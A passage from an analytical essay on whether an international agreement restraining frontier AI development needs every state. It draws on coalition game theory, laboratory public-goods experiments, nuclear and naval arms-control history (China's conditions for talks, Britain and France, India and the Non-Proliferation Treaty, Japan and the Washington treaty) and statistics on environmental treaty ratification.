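Models that treat states as equal describe frontier AI poorly, because a few states hold most of the capacity. Schelling includes larger players simply, by counting a player as two acting together if its choices affect others twice as much and their choices affect it twice as strongly.

Suppose two leading states count as three each and four smaller states count as one each, for a total of ten again. A leader that held back alone would lose 1.5. If both leaders held back, they would count as six together, and each would gain 7.5. If either left, the other would do better to stop holding back too, so an agreement between the two is stable, and the smaller states benefit without joining. Some proposals for AI begin with the United States and China alone, which would make sense under these assumptions. A leader that counted as four would gain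 by holding back even without an agreement.

Each leader might still hope that the other will replace it with a small state. One leader and one small state together count as four, which is just enough. That leader would gain 1.5 and the small state 0.5, while the leader outside would gain 12, compared with 7.5 if it joined.

An agreement between the two leading states would also not be enough if smaller states responded by doing more. They might attract the leaders' engineers, customers and investors while the leaders held back. If the smaller states replaced more than about 42% of what the leaders gave up, the leaders would be worse off than with no agreement, so they would need at least some of the smaller states to join.

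States that supply chips, or the machines that make them, may be necessary for a different reason. A supplier that trains no frontier models would contribute little by restraining itself, but it can slow the followers down by refusing to sell to them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could matter to an agreement in this way. A supplier could sell to anyone if it stayed outside the agreement, so it would lose sales by joining and might want compensation.

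The number of states that must join also depends on how far behind the leaders a system can be and still be dangerous. If only the most advanced systems are dangerous, it is enough for the leaders to hold back until someone else reaches their level. If systems a year or two behind are also dangerous, every state that can build one has to take part, and the number of such states will grow as training costs fall.

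### Starting with the willing

If an agreement can work without every state, the most willing states can start it and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) formally modelled this approach in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. An organisation that includes everyone from the start has to accommodate its most reluctant members, which tends to weaken its commitments. Commitments can be stronger if the keenest states start the organisation and admit others in order of willingness.

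For example, suppose an agreement needs the consent of all its members, and the strictest limits five states would choose to accept are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, where a higher number is stricter. All five together could agree on no more than 2. The two states willing to accept the strictest limits could agree on 8, and the third might later accept 8 rather than stay outside, even though it would have blocked that limit as a founder.

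This works only if outsiders lack a benefit that members get. Members of a trade agreement can withhold many of its benefits from outsiders, so latecomers have a reason to accept strict terms. In the ten-state example, outsiders already get the benefit, and once four states have signed, a fifth would lose 2.5 by joining. Willing states that started an AI agreement would probably have to offer members something they could deny to others, such as chips or access to the best models.

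Sequential admission also lets the early members write the rules. A latecomer can only accept them or stay out, and one that expects to grow stronger may fear being locked into them. The core group that Velasco and colleagues proposed for the AI summits has the same problem. Founders may see their control over the rules as an advantage, which would give other states more reason to be suspicious.

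### Laboratory groups that turned down a gain

Economists have tested several of these ideas by paying volunteers to play games based on them. Kosfeld and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Amsterdam with 164 people, who earned €23.90 on average. Of these, 88 played the main game in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds.

In each round, every player received 20 points and said whether they were willing to commit all of them to a common fund. The willing players learned their number and voted on whether to go ahead. A single vote against stopped them. If they went ahead, they shared a cost of 2 points and had to contribute everything, while the others contributed what they liked.

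In one version, each point in the fund gave every player 0.4 points. If three members went ahead, each would finish the round with about 23.3 points instead of 20, and a fourth player who contributed nothing would have 44. With four members, everyone would have 31.5. Players who cared only about their own points in that round should have gone ahead with three, but groups of three did so in only 23% of the 65 cases in which exactly three players were willing. When all four were willing, they went ahead 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. In the other version, each point gave every player 0.65 points, so two members could gain by going ahead. Pairs went ahead in 38% of cases and full groups in 91%.

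Players often refused to act without full membership, even when going ahead would have earned them more. Kosfeld and colleagues put this down largely to a dislike of unequal outcomes, which need not have been very strong. In the first version, three members would each gain 3.3 points by going ahead but fall 20.7 points behind the outsider, or an average of 6.9 points behind the other three players. Someone who minded each point of that average about half as much as losing a point would refuse. Players may also have refused strategically, because the groups stayed together and a refusal in one round might persuade the fourth player to join in the next.

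The groups reached an agreement in 43% of rounds in the first version and 60% in the second. Having the option of an agreement still helped in the first version, where players contributed 10.6 points on average, against 5.0 in control groups without it. In the second version, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When groups in the second version failed to agree, players contributed only 8.5 points. This may mean that failed negotiations leave people less cooperative than if they had never negotiated, though the less cooperative groups probably also failed more often.

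### Letting players choose the minimum

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, put 72 people in groups of six for 20 rounds. Each group first voted on the participation clause, which set the minimum number of members. Players then decided one at a time whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused. Contributing cost a player 10 and paid each of the six an average of 4.5.

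In half of the groups, every contribution brought this benefit, so a group earned the most if all six members joined. These groups chose a minimum of six in 72% of rounds, and all six joined in a clear majority of rounds.

For the other groups, contributions after the third added no benefit. With three members, each would gain 3.5 on average and each outsider 13.5, for a total of 51. With six members, everyone would gain 3.5, for a total of 21. Yet the full coalition formed in 18% of rounds and the three-member coalition in only 23%. Even when a group had chosen a minimum of three, a coalition of three formed only about half the time. A few players voted for a minimum of three and then refused to join when the coalition depended on them. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a later article by the same economists, describes profitable coalitions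 as "often deliberately blocked" when only some players need to join.

In some groups, three members received 5 from each contribution and three received 4. These groups voted much like the groups with equal players. That inequality is tiny compared with the differences between states in AI, and each of the four versions of the game had only three groups.

If governments behave as the volunteers did, the leading AI states might refuse an agreement that would benefit them because other states would benefit without accepting limits. A treaty with more members than it needs could then be easier to conclude than a smaller one. But the extra members would have to accept limits that achieved little, and they may be less willing to do that than the volunteers were to waste a few points.

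### Terms of entry and uncertain danger

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) found that few players joined a coalition that required members to contribute the amount that was best for them as a group. Contrary to theory, lower requirements did not attract more players. Letting each member propose a minimum contribution and binding all members to the lowest proposal helped. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that these coalitions still achieved less cooperation than groups in which everyone had to take part.

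This is a problem for states that want to found an agreement and admit others later. Latecomers may not join if they did not help write the rules, even if the founders relax them. Giving everyone a say could bring more states in, but binding them all to the lowest proposal would produce the weak commitments that Downs and colleagues wanted to avoid. A different voting rule is not an obvious solution either. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity with two kinds of majority voting. The rule affected how many joined and how much they committed to, but did not significantly affect the total benefit.

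In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg studied groups that had to make enough effort to avoid a disaster. Groups that knew how much effort was enough usually succeeded, while those that knew only that the amount fell within a wide range usually failed. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), they varied the width of the range and found that groups cooperated much better once little uncertainty remained.

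Uncertainty about how much effort is needed to avoid disaster can remove a player's incentive to contribute. Suppose that each of ten players would lose 15 in a disaster and must give up 1 to supply a unit of effort. If everyone knows that avoiding disaster takes 150 units, the player who supplies the last one avoids losing 15. If the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, each extra unit in that range lowers the risk by one percentage point and each player's expected loss by only 0.15. The group's expected loss falls by 1.5, so the extra unit benefits the group but leaves the player who supplies it worse off.

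Nobody knows what level of capability would make an AI system catastrophic, so governments are in a situation closer to that of the groups that failed. Better measurements of dangerous capabilities might help, but if the 2014 result also applies to AI, a modest improvement would make little difference.

### From volunteers to governments

Experimenters can change one rule and leave the others alone, which nobody can do with real treaties. Volunteers who turn down a profitable agreement have no military secrets to protect or elections to worry about, so resentment of free riders is a more likely explanation. Ministers and voters may feel the same resentment. Kosfeld and colleagues mention the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without American participation. But the withdrawal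 also made the protocol less effective, so his doubts may have had nothing to do with fairness.

The percentages from these games don't indicate how often governments would refuse. The Amsterdam players earned about €1.20 a round, so they lost very little by refusing, and they didn't have to persuade a cabinet or a legislature. They also had 20 attempts, and full groups became much better at reaching agreement with practice. States seldom get that many chances at the same treaty. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of such experiments, lists the lack of opportunities to learn among the main barriers to cooperation, along with the cost of institutions and the remaining temptation to free-ride.

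The games also leave out most of the enforcement problem. Once the Amsterdam players had agreed, they could not withhold their points. In an additional version with 52 players, members could withhold points, but a penalty made doing so pointless. The results were similar, except that players learned more slowly. No authority could impose such a penalty on the United States or China, so a state that joined an AI agreement would take a risk that these volunteers did not face.

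## Case histories from nuclear and naval arms talks

Governments that refuse arms talks have much more at stake than the volunteers in Amsterdam did. Several have said in advance what would persuade them to join, so outsiders can check whether they changed their position when circumstances changed. China has the longest record of stating such conditions. It is also one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, so its reasons for staying out of nuclear talks deserve the most attention here.

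### China's conditions since 1982

In June 1982 Huang Hua, then China's foreign minister, told a special session of the UN General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union should stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. China and the other nuclear powers, he said, would then stop as well and negotiate reductions of their own. Because the condition included a number, other governments could check whether the superpowers had met it.

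By the end of the 1980s, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating to cut their long-range nuclear forces by about half, Chinese diplomats had stopped naming a number and begun to ask for drastic reductions instead. Wu (2019), a Chinese arms control scholar writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a later version of this position, under which countries with the largest arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions" and the others should join talks when "conditions are ripe". In its 2010 defence white paper, China also asked for the cuts to be verifiable, legally binding and irreversible, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* (2019).

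The superpowers have made deeper cuts than the 1982 condition required. The United States had about 23,000 warheads that year and the Soviet Union more than 30,000, and by 2010 Washington and Moscow had each cut their totals by more than half. They did not meet the rest of the condition, because neither stopped improving its weapons.

In 2019 the first Trump administration began pressing China to join a successor to New START. Trump said in May that the Chinese would very much like to take part, but in July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said they would not. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American envoy published a photograph of Chinese flags in front of empty seats. Two weeks later Fu Cong, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would happily join the next day if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal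 to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

Fu's offer was easier to check than a demand for drastic reductions, but much harsher than the 1982 formula. The Arms Control Association estimated in 2019 that the United States had 6,185 warheads and China had 290, so the United States would have had to give up about 95% of its arsenal instead of half.

Refusals since then have used similar language. In August 2025 Trump predicted that China would be willing to discuss denuclearisation, and two days later the spokesman Guo Jiakun called the idea "unreasonable and unrealistic", according to The Telegraph India's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US, Russia 'unreasonable'*. Guo cited differences in force levels, but also in security environment and nuclear policy, and the last two might well remain if the United States cut its arsenal. In February 2026, three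 weeks after New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that any new agreement had to include China. Mao Ning replied the next day that this was unfair, irrational and impossible "at this stage", according to *US Push for China's Nuclear Talks Involvement is Unfair and Unfeasible* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. That qualification, which leaves room for a later stage but does not describe one, appeared again when she refused in October.

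### The Shenzhen summit

Five weeks after the October refusal, on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first time all three had met. They issued a four-point declaration, which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times printed in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase the supply of refined petroleum products, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. On nuclear weapons, they repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev formula and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

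The nuclear point is two sentences long, with no limit, cut, inspection or date. The leaders did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty, which Trump has wanted since his first term, or the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. Foreign Minister Wang Yi promised only that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. (Trump and Xi also talked about AI that day, in a separate meeting.)

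Kang reports that Xi used the summit to propose regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. The leaders also left both out of the declaration, so it is hard to blame the thin text entirely on Chinese reluctance.

China may have offered more in private. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. If that is accurate, China is again setting a numerical condition, and one far less demanding than Fu's offer, since the United States would still have about five times as many warheads as China after giving up 2,000.

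There are good reasons to doubt it. China has not stated this demand publicly, and in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty's summary of the interview, the cut of 2,000 sounds more like a hypothetical example than a demand. In 2019 and 2025, Trump had also announced that China was interested, and Chinese spokesmen contradicted him both times. After the summit, he told Reuters that Xi agreed with the concept of limits, but that it was very hard for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to say it would give up half.

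### Testing the capacity explanation with numbers

If China stays out of nuclear arms talks because its arsenal is relatively small, it should become more willing to join as the gap with larger arsenals narrows. That gap has narrowed considerably since 2019.

| Estimate | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, 2019 | 6,185 | 290 | 21 to 1 |
| All warheads, January 2026 | 5,042 | 620 | 8 to 1 |
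| Without retired American warheads, 2019 | 3,800 | 290 | 13 to 1 |
| Without retired American warheads, 2023 | 3,708 | 410 | 9 to 1 |

The 2026 figures are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. If the American stockpile, excluding retired warheads, is still about 3,700, that ratio is now about 6 to 1.

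China's stated position barely changed in these years, but some of its language has become less accurate. In 2019, Wu could fairly describe the Chinese force as an order of magnitude (literally ten times) smaller than the American and Russian ones. That is no longer true of the American arsenal by either count. Mao Ning still used the Chinese term for an order of magnitude in October 2026, in the remarks that the news site ifeng published, although in ordinary speech the term can mean that two things are not comparable.

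This counts against the idea that China is waiting for a particular ratio, but less so against its actual demand for American and Russian cuts. The ratio fell mostly because China built more. If the American total had stayed at 6,185, China's growth alone would have brought the ratio down to 10 to 1, while the American reductions alone would have brought it only to about 17 to 1. Even those reductions probably consisted mainly of dismantling retired warheads, since the rest of the stockpile hardly changed. Since 2019, the United States has made almost none of the drastic cuts that China wants. The expiry of New START also ended the last legally binding limits on the two largest arsenals, so in that respect the 2010 condition is further from being met than when China published it.

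The numbers also depend on what negotiators decide to count. New START covered only deployed warheads, and the Arms Control Association reported in 2019 that China was believed to keep its warheads separate from its missiles. Under the treaty's rules, China would have had about 20 warheads, one for each nuclear-capable bomber. The United States had 1,365, or about 68 times as many. Thomas Countryman, a former American official who chaired the association's board, told Congress that holding China to the New START limits would mean either approving a fivefold increase in its stockpile or cutting American and Russian deployments to China's level.

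Outsiders cannot be sure how many nuclear warheads China has. In 2012 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, estimated that it had 1,600 to 1,800, while most Western estimates were around 240. Few analysts accepted his figure, but China published nothing that would have settled the matter. China rests its case on having few weapons, and that case would be more convincing if it said how many it had.

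### Why China might refuse

China may mean what it says. It has engaged in arms control before, taking part in the test ban negotiations of the 1990s, and in 2008 it led experts from the five recognised nuclear powers in compiling a glossary of nuclear terms. The Chinese scholar Li Bin told the Arms Control Association that China should consider joining a three-way treaty if the treaty counted total arsenals instead of deployed warheads, because this would show the commitment that China expects from the other two. The offer did not come from a government official, but it suggests that at least some Chinese experts take the condition seriously.

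Missile defence gives China another reason to feel weaker than the warhead counts suggest. If, to use an invented figure, a tenth of each country's warheads survived a surprise attack, China would have about 60 left and Russia about 540. A defence able to stop 50 would then remove most of China's ability to retaliate but hardly affect Russia's. Wu argues that any talks must cover offensive and defensive weapons together, and that unlimited American missile defence drives the Chinese build-up. The problem has probably grown since he wrote. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, notes that the United States is now building Golden Dome, a defence system with interceptors in space.

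Still, a sincere condition should be one that somebody could meet. Since dropping its 1982 figure of half, China has not publicly said what American cuts would be enough, other than cuts to China's own level, and Fu admitted that he expected the United States to decline his offer. Such a condition has the same effect as a refusal, whether or not those who set it believe it is fair.

Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, thinks Beijing has perfected "talking for the sake of talking", using the promise of dialogue and the threat to end it to win concessions from Washington. On this reading, the size of China's arsenal is a pretext. China's decision to suspend its consultations because of arms sales to Taiwan fits this well, and so does its build-up. A state that expects to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 would lose by accepting a freeze in 2026,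 as in the simple model of a weaker state that expects to catch up.

But China refused to join talks for decades before the build-up began. Its arsenal grew slowly from the early 1980s to 2019, and delay gained it little. A wish to finish building can explain its refusals of the past few years, but probably not its long-standing position. That wish is also a concern about relative capacity, though about the future ratio rather than the present one, so China's stated reason could be misleading without being completely false. Americans have also accused their own government of hiding its motives. Countryman told Congress in 2019 that the demand to include China was a pretext for letting New START expire.

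A third explanation is that China fears inspection. Wu writes that Chinese nuclear forces depend on concealment and mobility, and that inspections like those between the United States and Russia would undermine them. This is the transparency problem that Coe and Vaynman described. Li's proposal would make it worse. To count every warhead, inspectors would need access to the bases where China stores them, while New START inspectors mostly needed to see missiles and bombers.

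But Wu does not think security explains all of the secrecy. He attributes China's lack of transparency to political and cultural traditions, and says the country could be substantially more open without endangering itself. Secrecy also does not fit the timing of the original condition, because in 1982 the superpowers relied on satellites to verify their missile limits, and routine inspections came only with the INF Treaty. Concealment may matter less now, too, since satellite images have shown around 300 new missile silos in China since 2021, although an inspector could still learn which of them were empty.

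Trump said in the Fox News interview that he was open to inspections in all three countries, which is unlikely to reassure a government with this worry. But China has also rejected calls for new agreements to give notice of missile tests, which would require no inspectors.

Each explanation seems to account for a different part of the record. China's condition probably began as the sincere view of a small nuclear power, and it has become more convenient as the arsenal has grown. Fear of inspection would make China refuse many treaties even if the United States did cut deeply. Two offers would help test these explanations. If Washington proposed a real cut of 2,000 warheads and China still declined to talk, it would be much more likely that the condition is a pretext. If China accepted a cap on missiles and bombers without inspections, inspection would probably have been the main obstacle.

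### Britain and France set similar conditions

Britain and France, like China, were small nuclear powers that asked the superpowers to go first. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only as many medium-range missiles in Europe as Britain and France had between them. They had 162: 64 on British submarines, 80 on French submarines and 18 on land in France. Soviet negotiators said through 1983 that these forces had to count in any deal with the United States on missiles in Europe.

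The British and French governments refused. They were not parties to the negotiations, and they regarded their missiles as a last resort that they could not trade against one category of Soviet weapon. The Soviet offer would not have capped their forces directly, but both countries were planning to modernise them. If each new British or French weapon had entitled the Soviet Union to another of its own, allies would have pressed Britain and France to hold back. Both governments feared that other states' talks would lead to limits they had never discussed, which makes this close to a pure case of fear of entanglement.

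At the UN General Assembly in September 1983, President François Mitterrand set three conditions for France to join nuclear arms talks. First, the superpowers had to reduce the great difference between their arsenals and those of the other nuclear powers. Second, the imbalance in conventional forces in Europe had to be corrected and chemical weapons banned. Third, the competition in anti-missile, anti-submarine and anti-satellite weapons had to stop. Britain was less specific, promising to review its position if the superpowers' arsenals came down very substantially and Soviet defences did not significantly improve.

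Some of this happened. The superpowers made their deep cuts after 1987, a 1990 treaty limited conventional forces in Europe, and most of the world banned chemical weapons in 1993. Competition in missile defence continued, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty that had restricted it. Britain and France reduced their arsenals on their own after the Cold War, and France dismantled its land-based missiles, but neither joined the American-Russian negotiations. In its 1997 election manifesto, the British Labour Party promised to bring British weapons into multilateral talks once it was satisfied with progress towards eliminating nuclear weapons globally. That was a more distant condition than the one Britain had set in 1983.

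So Britain and France, both democracies allied with Washington, behaved rather like China. They said that the largest powers should cut first, and they still stayed out after those powers had cut a great deal. Analysts who treat China's condition as proof of bad faith should probably explain why the British and French ones were different. One difference is that Britain and France were shrinking their forces for much of this time, while China has been expanding. Another is that China already has more warheads than France and Britain combined, which estimates put at about 290 and 225 respectively.

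Russian officials have pushed for Britain and France to join any multilateral arms control talks, which is a new form of an old Soviet demand. The European Council on Foreign Relations says the two countries have been reluctant to go beyond the existing meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers, mainly because their arsenals are smaller. It also thinks their participation might help bring China in. That is plausible, since China would no longer be the only small nuclear power in the talks, but each of the three could also wait for the others.

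In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French missiles, which cleared the way for the INF Treaty the next year. The superpowers could accept leaving those missiles out because the British and French forces were small compared with their own. In 2019 and 2020, by contrast, American negotiators held back an extension of New START, partly because they hoped for a treaty that included China.

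### India and the date that defined a nuclear power

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 based states' legal obligations on their past capacity. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified, including China, which had carried out its first test in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. Every other state could join only by giving up nuclear weapons and accepting international inspections, from which the five were exempt.

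India had helped negotiate the treaty. With other non-aligned countries, it had argued that states with and without nuclear weapons should accept balanced obligations, a principle the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1965. India also wanted protection against nuclear attack. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. In 1967 India sent an envoy to Moscow, Washington and other capitals to ask about guarantees, but he obtained none that satisfied his government. India then refused to sign the treaty, calling it discriminatory, and has never joined.

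India's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a clear case of lock-in. India had the scientists and reactors to build a bomb, but joining the treaty would have permanently barred it from building one while its rival, China, kept its weapons. India tested a device in 1974, but this did not change its legal status, because the treaty counts only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear powers. Changing that date would require the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers, among others, and each has an obvious reason to refuse.

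As with China, India had reasons of both principle and self-interest to refuse, so it is hard to say how much each counted. Some Indian officials sincerely objected to unequal rules, and others wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Inspection alone does not seem to have been the decisive obstacle. In 1968 India refused inspection combined with disarmament and a lower legal status. Under a deal with the United States that other nuclear suppliers approved in 2008, it opened many of its civilian reactors to international inspectors in return for access to nuclear trade, but kept its weapons and military plants closed to them.

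A favourable definition was not enough to bring states in. China and France both qualified as nuclear powers under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but stayed outside it until 1992. China had spent years denouncing the treaty as discriminatory, even though its terms favoured China.

Negotiators would face a similar choice if they gave leading states special rights in an AI agreement. They could name those states, set a cutoff date, or set a level of computing power that any state could reach later. The core group that Velasco and colleagues suggested for the AI summits is much less rigid than the 1967 date because convenors could reapply its criteria as capabilities change. A permanent list would give any country that expected to build frontier systems soon the same reason to stay out that India had.

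### Japan accepts a smaller navy

Unlike China and India, Japan signed an agreement that made it formally inferior. At a conference in Washington that began in November 1921, the United States proposed that the main naval powers scrap many of their battleships and limit the rest by total tonnage. Under the treaty they signed in February 1922, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of these large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5 to 5 to 3.

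Japanese naval officers wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. They believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% larger than the defending one. At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, which in theory was too little for a successful attack across the Pacific, but at 60% it would be 67% larger. The dispute was about whether Japan could defend itself, as well as about prestige.

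Japan accepted 60% partly because its navy was taking close to a third of the national budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, also understood that the United States could build far more ships if the race continued, so Japan's ratio would probably be worse without a treaty. In the terms of the earlier model, Japan had high costs and expected its share to shrink. The United States and Britain also agreed in return not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made an attack on Japan much harder.

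American codebreakers had been reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to. The American negotiators could therefore hold firm. The treaty needed no inspectors, so the Japanese did not have to worry about what inspectors might see, as China does today.

France accepted its low ratio for battleships only on condition that it did not apply to smaller ships and submarines. The convenors also left out some powers, including Soviet Russia, which protested. The Soviet fleet was in such poor condition that the country's absence did little to weaken the agreement.

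The arrangement did not last. Katō's chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, had opposed the ratio from the start, and many officers also resented it. When the government accepted limits on cruisers and other ships at a conference in London in 1930, the navy's hardliners accused it of overriding the military, and an ultranationalist shot the prime minister later that year. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of new talks after the other powers refused to accept equal limits. The treaty limits expired at the end of that year.

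Industrial capacity explains why Japan signed the treaty better than it explains why Japan left. American industry was still far larger than Japan's in 1934, so Katō Tomosaburō's argument was as strong as before. The changes were mainly in who held power in Tokyo and what they wanted to do in China. Once the United States began building in earnest, especially under a huge programme that Congress approved in 1940, Japanese planners could see their fleet falling well below the 60% of American strength that the treaty had allowed, so leaving was likely to put Japan in a weaker position than staying.

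### What a few cases can support

In all these cases, governments compared their forces with those of others and worried about making a temporary weakness permanent, but the comparison did not determine what they did. Japan accepted an inferior position and later rejected it, although its industrial disadvantage was much the same. China kept its stance even as its disadvantage shrank. Britain, France and China all stayed out after the superpowers had made large cuts, and none of the three was brought into negotiations on limits by others meeting its published conditions.

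These cases are too few to establish that stated thresholds are meaningless, or that weaker states join only when they expect to fall further behind. They are also not a random sample, since they are famous because a state refused or an agreement collapsed. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for many years, but all three joined in the 1990s, South Africa after dismantling its bombs. Using those three cases instead of India would suggest that hold-outs usually join once their governments and their security change.

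The cases are also not independent of one another. Mitterrand spoke a year after Huang Hua, before the same assembly and about the same two arsenals, so his conditions may resemble Huang's partly because he imitated them. Counting them as two separate confirmations would exaggerate the evidence. The sources are also uneven. Historians can read the telegrams that Tokyo sent to its delegation in 1921, but the sources for China in 2026 are mostly press briefings, in which a spokeswoman gives the explanation her government wants foreigners to hear.

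The history is more useful for ruling out assumptions than for making predictions. Japan's signature shows that a great power can accept a smaller share, at least for a time, if it gets something in return and expects to do worse without a deal. The British and French record shows that a state can ask others to disarm first without being an adversary of the West. Neither case shows how likely China is to accept a limit on AI, where it is much closer to the United States than it has ever been in warheads.

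## Treaty statistics and rules on who must ratify

Researchers count ratifications across many treaties to learn which terms usually attract states and which put them off, because a handful of famous refusals cannot show this. They have mostly studied environmental treaties, because there are hundreds of them and many are open to every country. Only a dozen or two arms control treaties have ever been open to all countries, which is too few for the same method.

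### Do demanding treaties attract fewer members?

Many scholars believe that governments must choose between a strict treaty with few members and a loose one with many. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets or aid for poorer members, and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. They then used a negative binomial model, a regression suited to counts that vary widely, to estimate how much each feature changed the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

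| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Aid open to all members | +79% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |

Targets discouraged countries from joining, as the conventional view predicts, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. The researchers had expected secretariats to attract members. They suggest this did not happen because treaties with their own secretariats may be more ambitious.

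The encouraging result on monitoring is too uncertain to rely on for AI. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 43%, so the data are compatible with a substantial deterrent effect. The study also recorded only whether a treaty had any monitoring, so it counted a duty to send in reports the same as a visit from inspectors. A government that accepts reporting on its wetlands might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre. Bernauer and colleagues also concede that they cannot rule out that the result arose because most monitoring and enforcement provisions in these treaties are too weak to deter anyone.

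Aid to developing countries has the largest estimated effect, at about seven and a half times as many ratifications. Some of that increase is probably not caused by the aid, since diplomats have most reason to offer it when they want developing countries to join. Still, the effect was stronger among the poorest countries, where money should matter most. An AI agreement that offered computing power or training might attract many members in the same way, though such an offer seems unlikely to persuade the United States or China.

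The main estimates also treat all countries alike, so a ratification by Tonga counts as much as one by China. Repeating the analysis for groups of countries divided by population, income and type of government gave similar results. But even a good estimate of how many states will join does not show whether the important ones will. The model predicted 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol and the data record 109, but the United States never ratified it.

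*A comparison of international and domestic sources of global governance dynamics*, a 2010 article by the same four researchers, found that a country was more likely to ratify an environmental treaty when others had already done so and when it belonged to more international organisations. This might mean that early members draw in later ones, but an undemanding treaty would produce much the same pattern even if no country influenced another. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies, including Jana von Stein's 2008 study of the climate treaties, for the finding that flexible terms and escape clauses bring in more countries.

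Flexibility may also explain why studies rarely find the expected trade-off. Gilligan (2004) showed in a formal model that it arises only when all members must set their policy at the same level. If each can accept a different level, a reluctant state can join without weakening the policies of keener members. His example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, whose 23 founders did not exclude any state for being too protectionist. A later paper on the same regime, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, agrees that the few studies comparing treaties in this way have found little support for the trade-off. An AI agreement could set different levels for reporting duties, but a cap on dangerous training runs would lose much of its value if one member's cap were far higher than the rest.

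### Treaties that nobody wrote

All these studies have a selection problem. Negotiators write a treaty to suit the states they expect to join, so its membership does not show which states would have joined a stricter one.

Suppose there are 100 states and two problems, each to be addressed by a treaty. For the first problem, 85 states would join a treaty without inspections and 80 would join one with them. For the second, 80 would join without inspections but only 30 with them. Sensible negotiators include inspections in the first treaty and leave them out of the second. A researcher who compares the two treaties finds 80 members in each and concludes that inspections do not affect membership, although adding them to the second treaty would have reduced its membership by 50.

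Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter states, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do too, and that negotiators may keep the toughest problems off the agenda. They argue, however, that if treaties merely reflected what everybody already wanted, all of them would attract about the same number of members, whereas the totals range from 1 to 180. This range shows that negotiators do not anticipate everything, but they may still anticipate a lot. In the invented example, they only had to know which treaty could survive inspections.

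The problem is probably worse in arms control. If Coe and Vaynman are right that states often reject inspections because of what else inspectors would learn, then the deals lost for this reason never became treaties, and ratification counts can't include them. The statistics are therefore more useful for designing the terms of an AI treaty that governments already want than for judging whether they would want one.

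### The test ban's 44 named states

Drafters can try to deal with hold-outs through the clause that sets when a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has one of the most demanding of these clauses. It enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* describes these states as the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. This test of capacity was broad enough to include Bangladesh and Peru as well as the nuclear powers.

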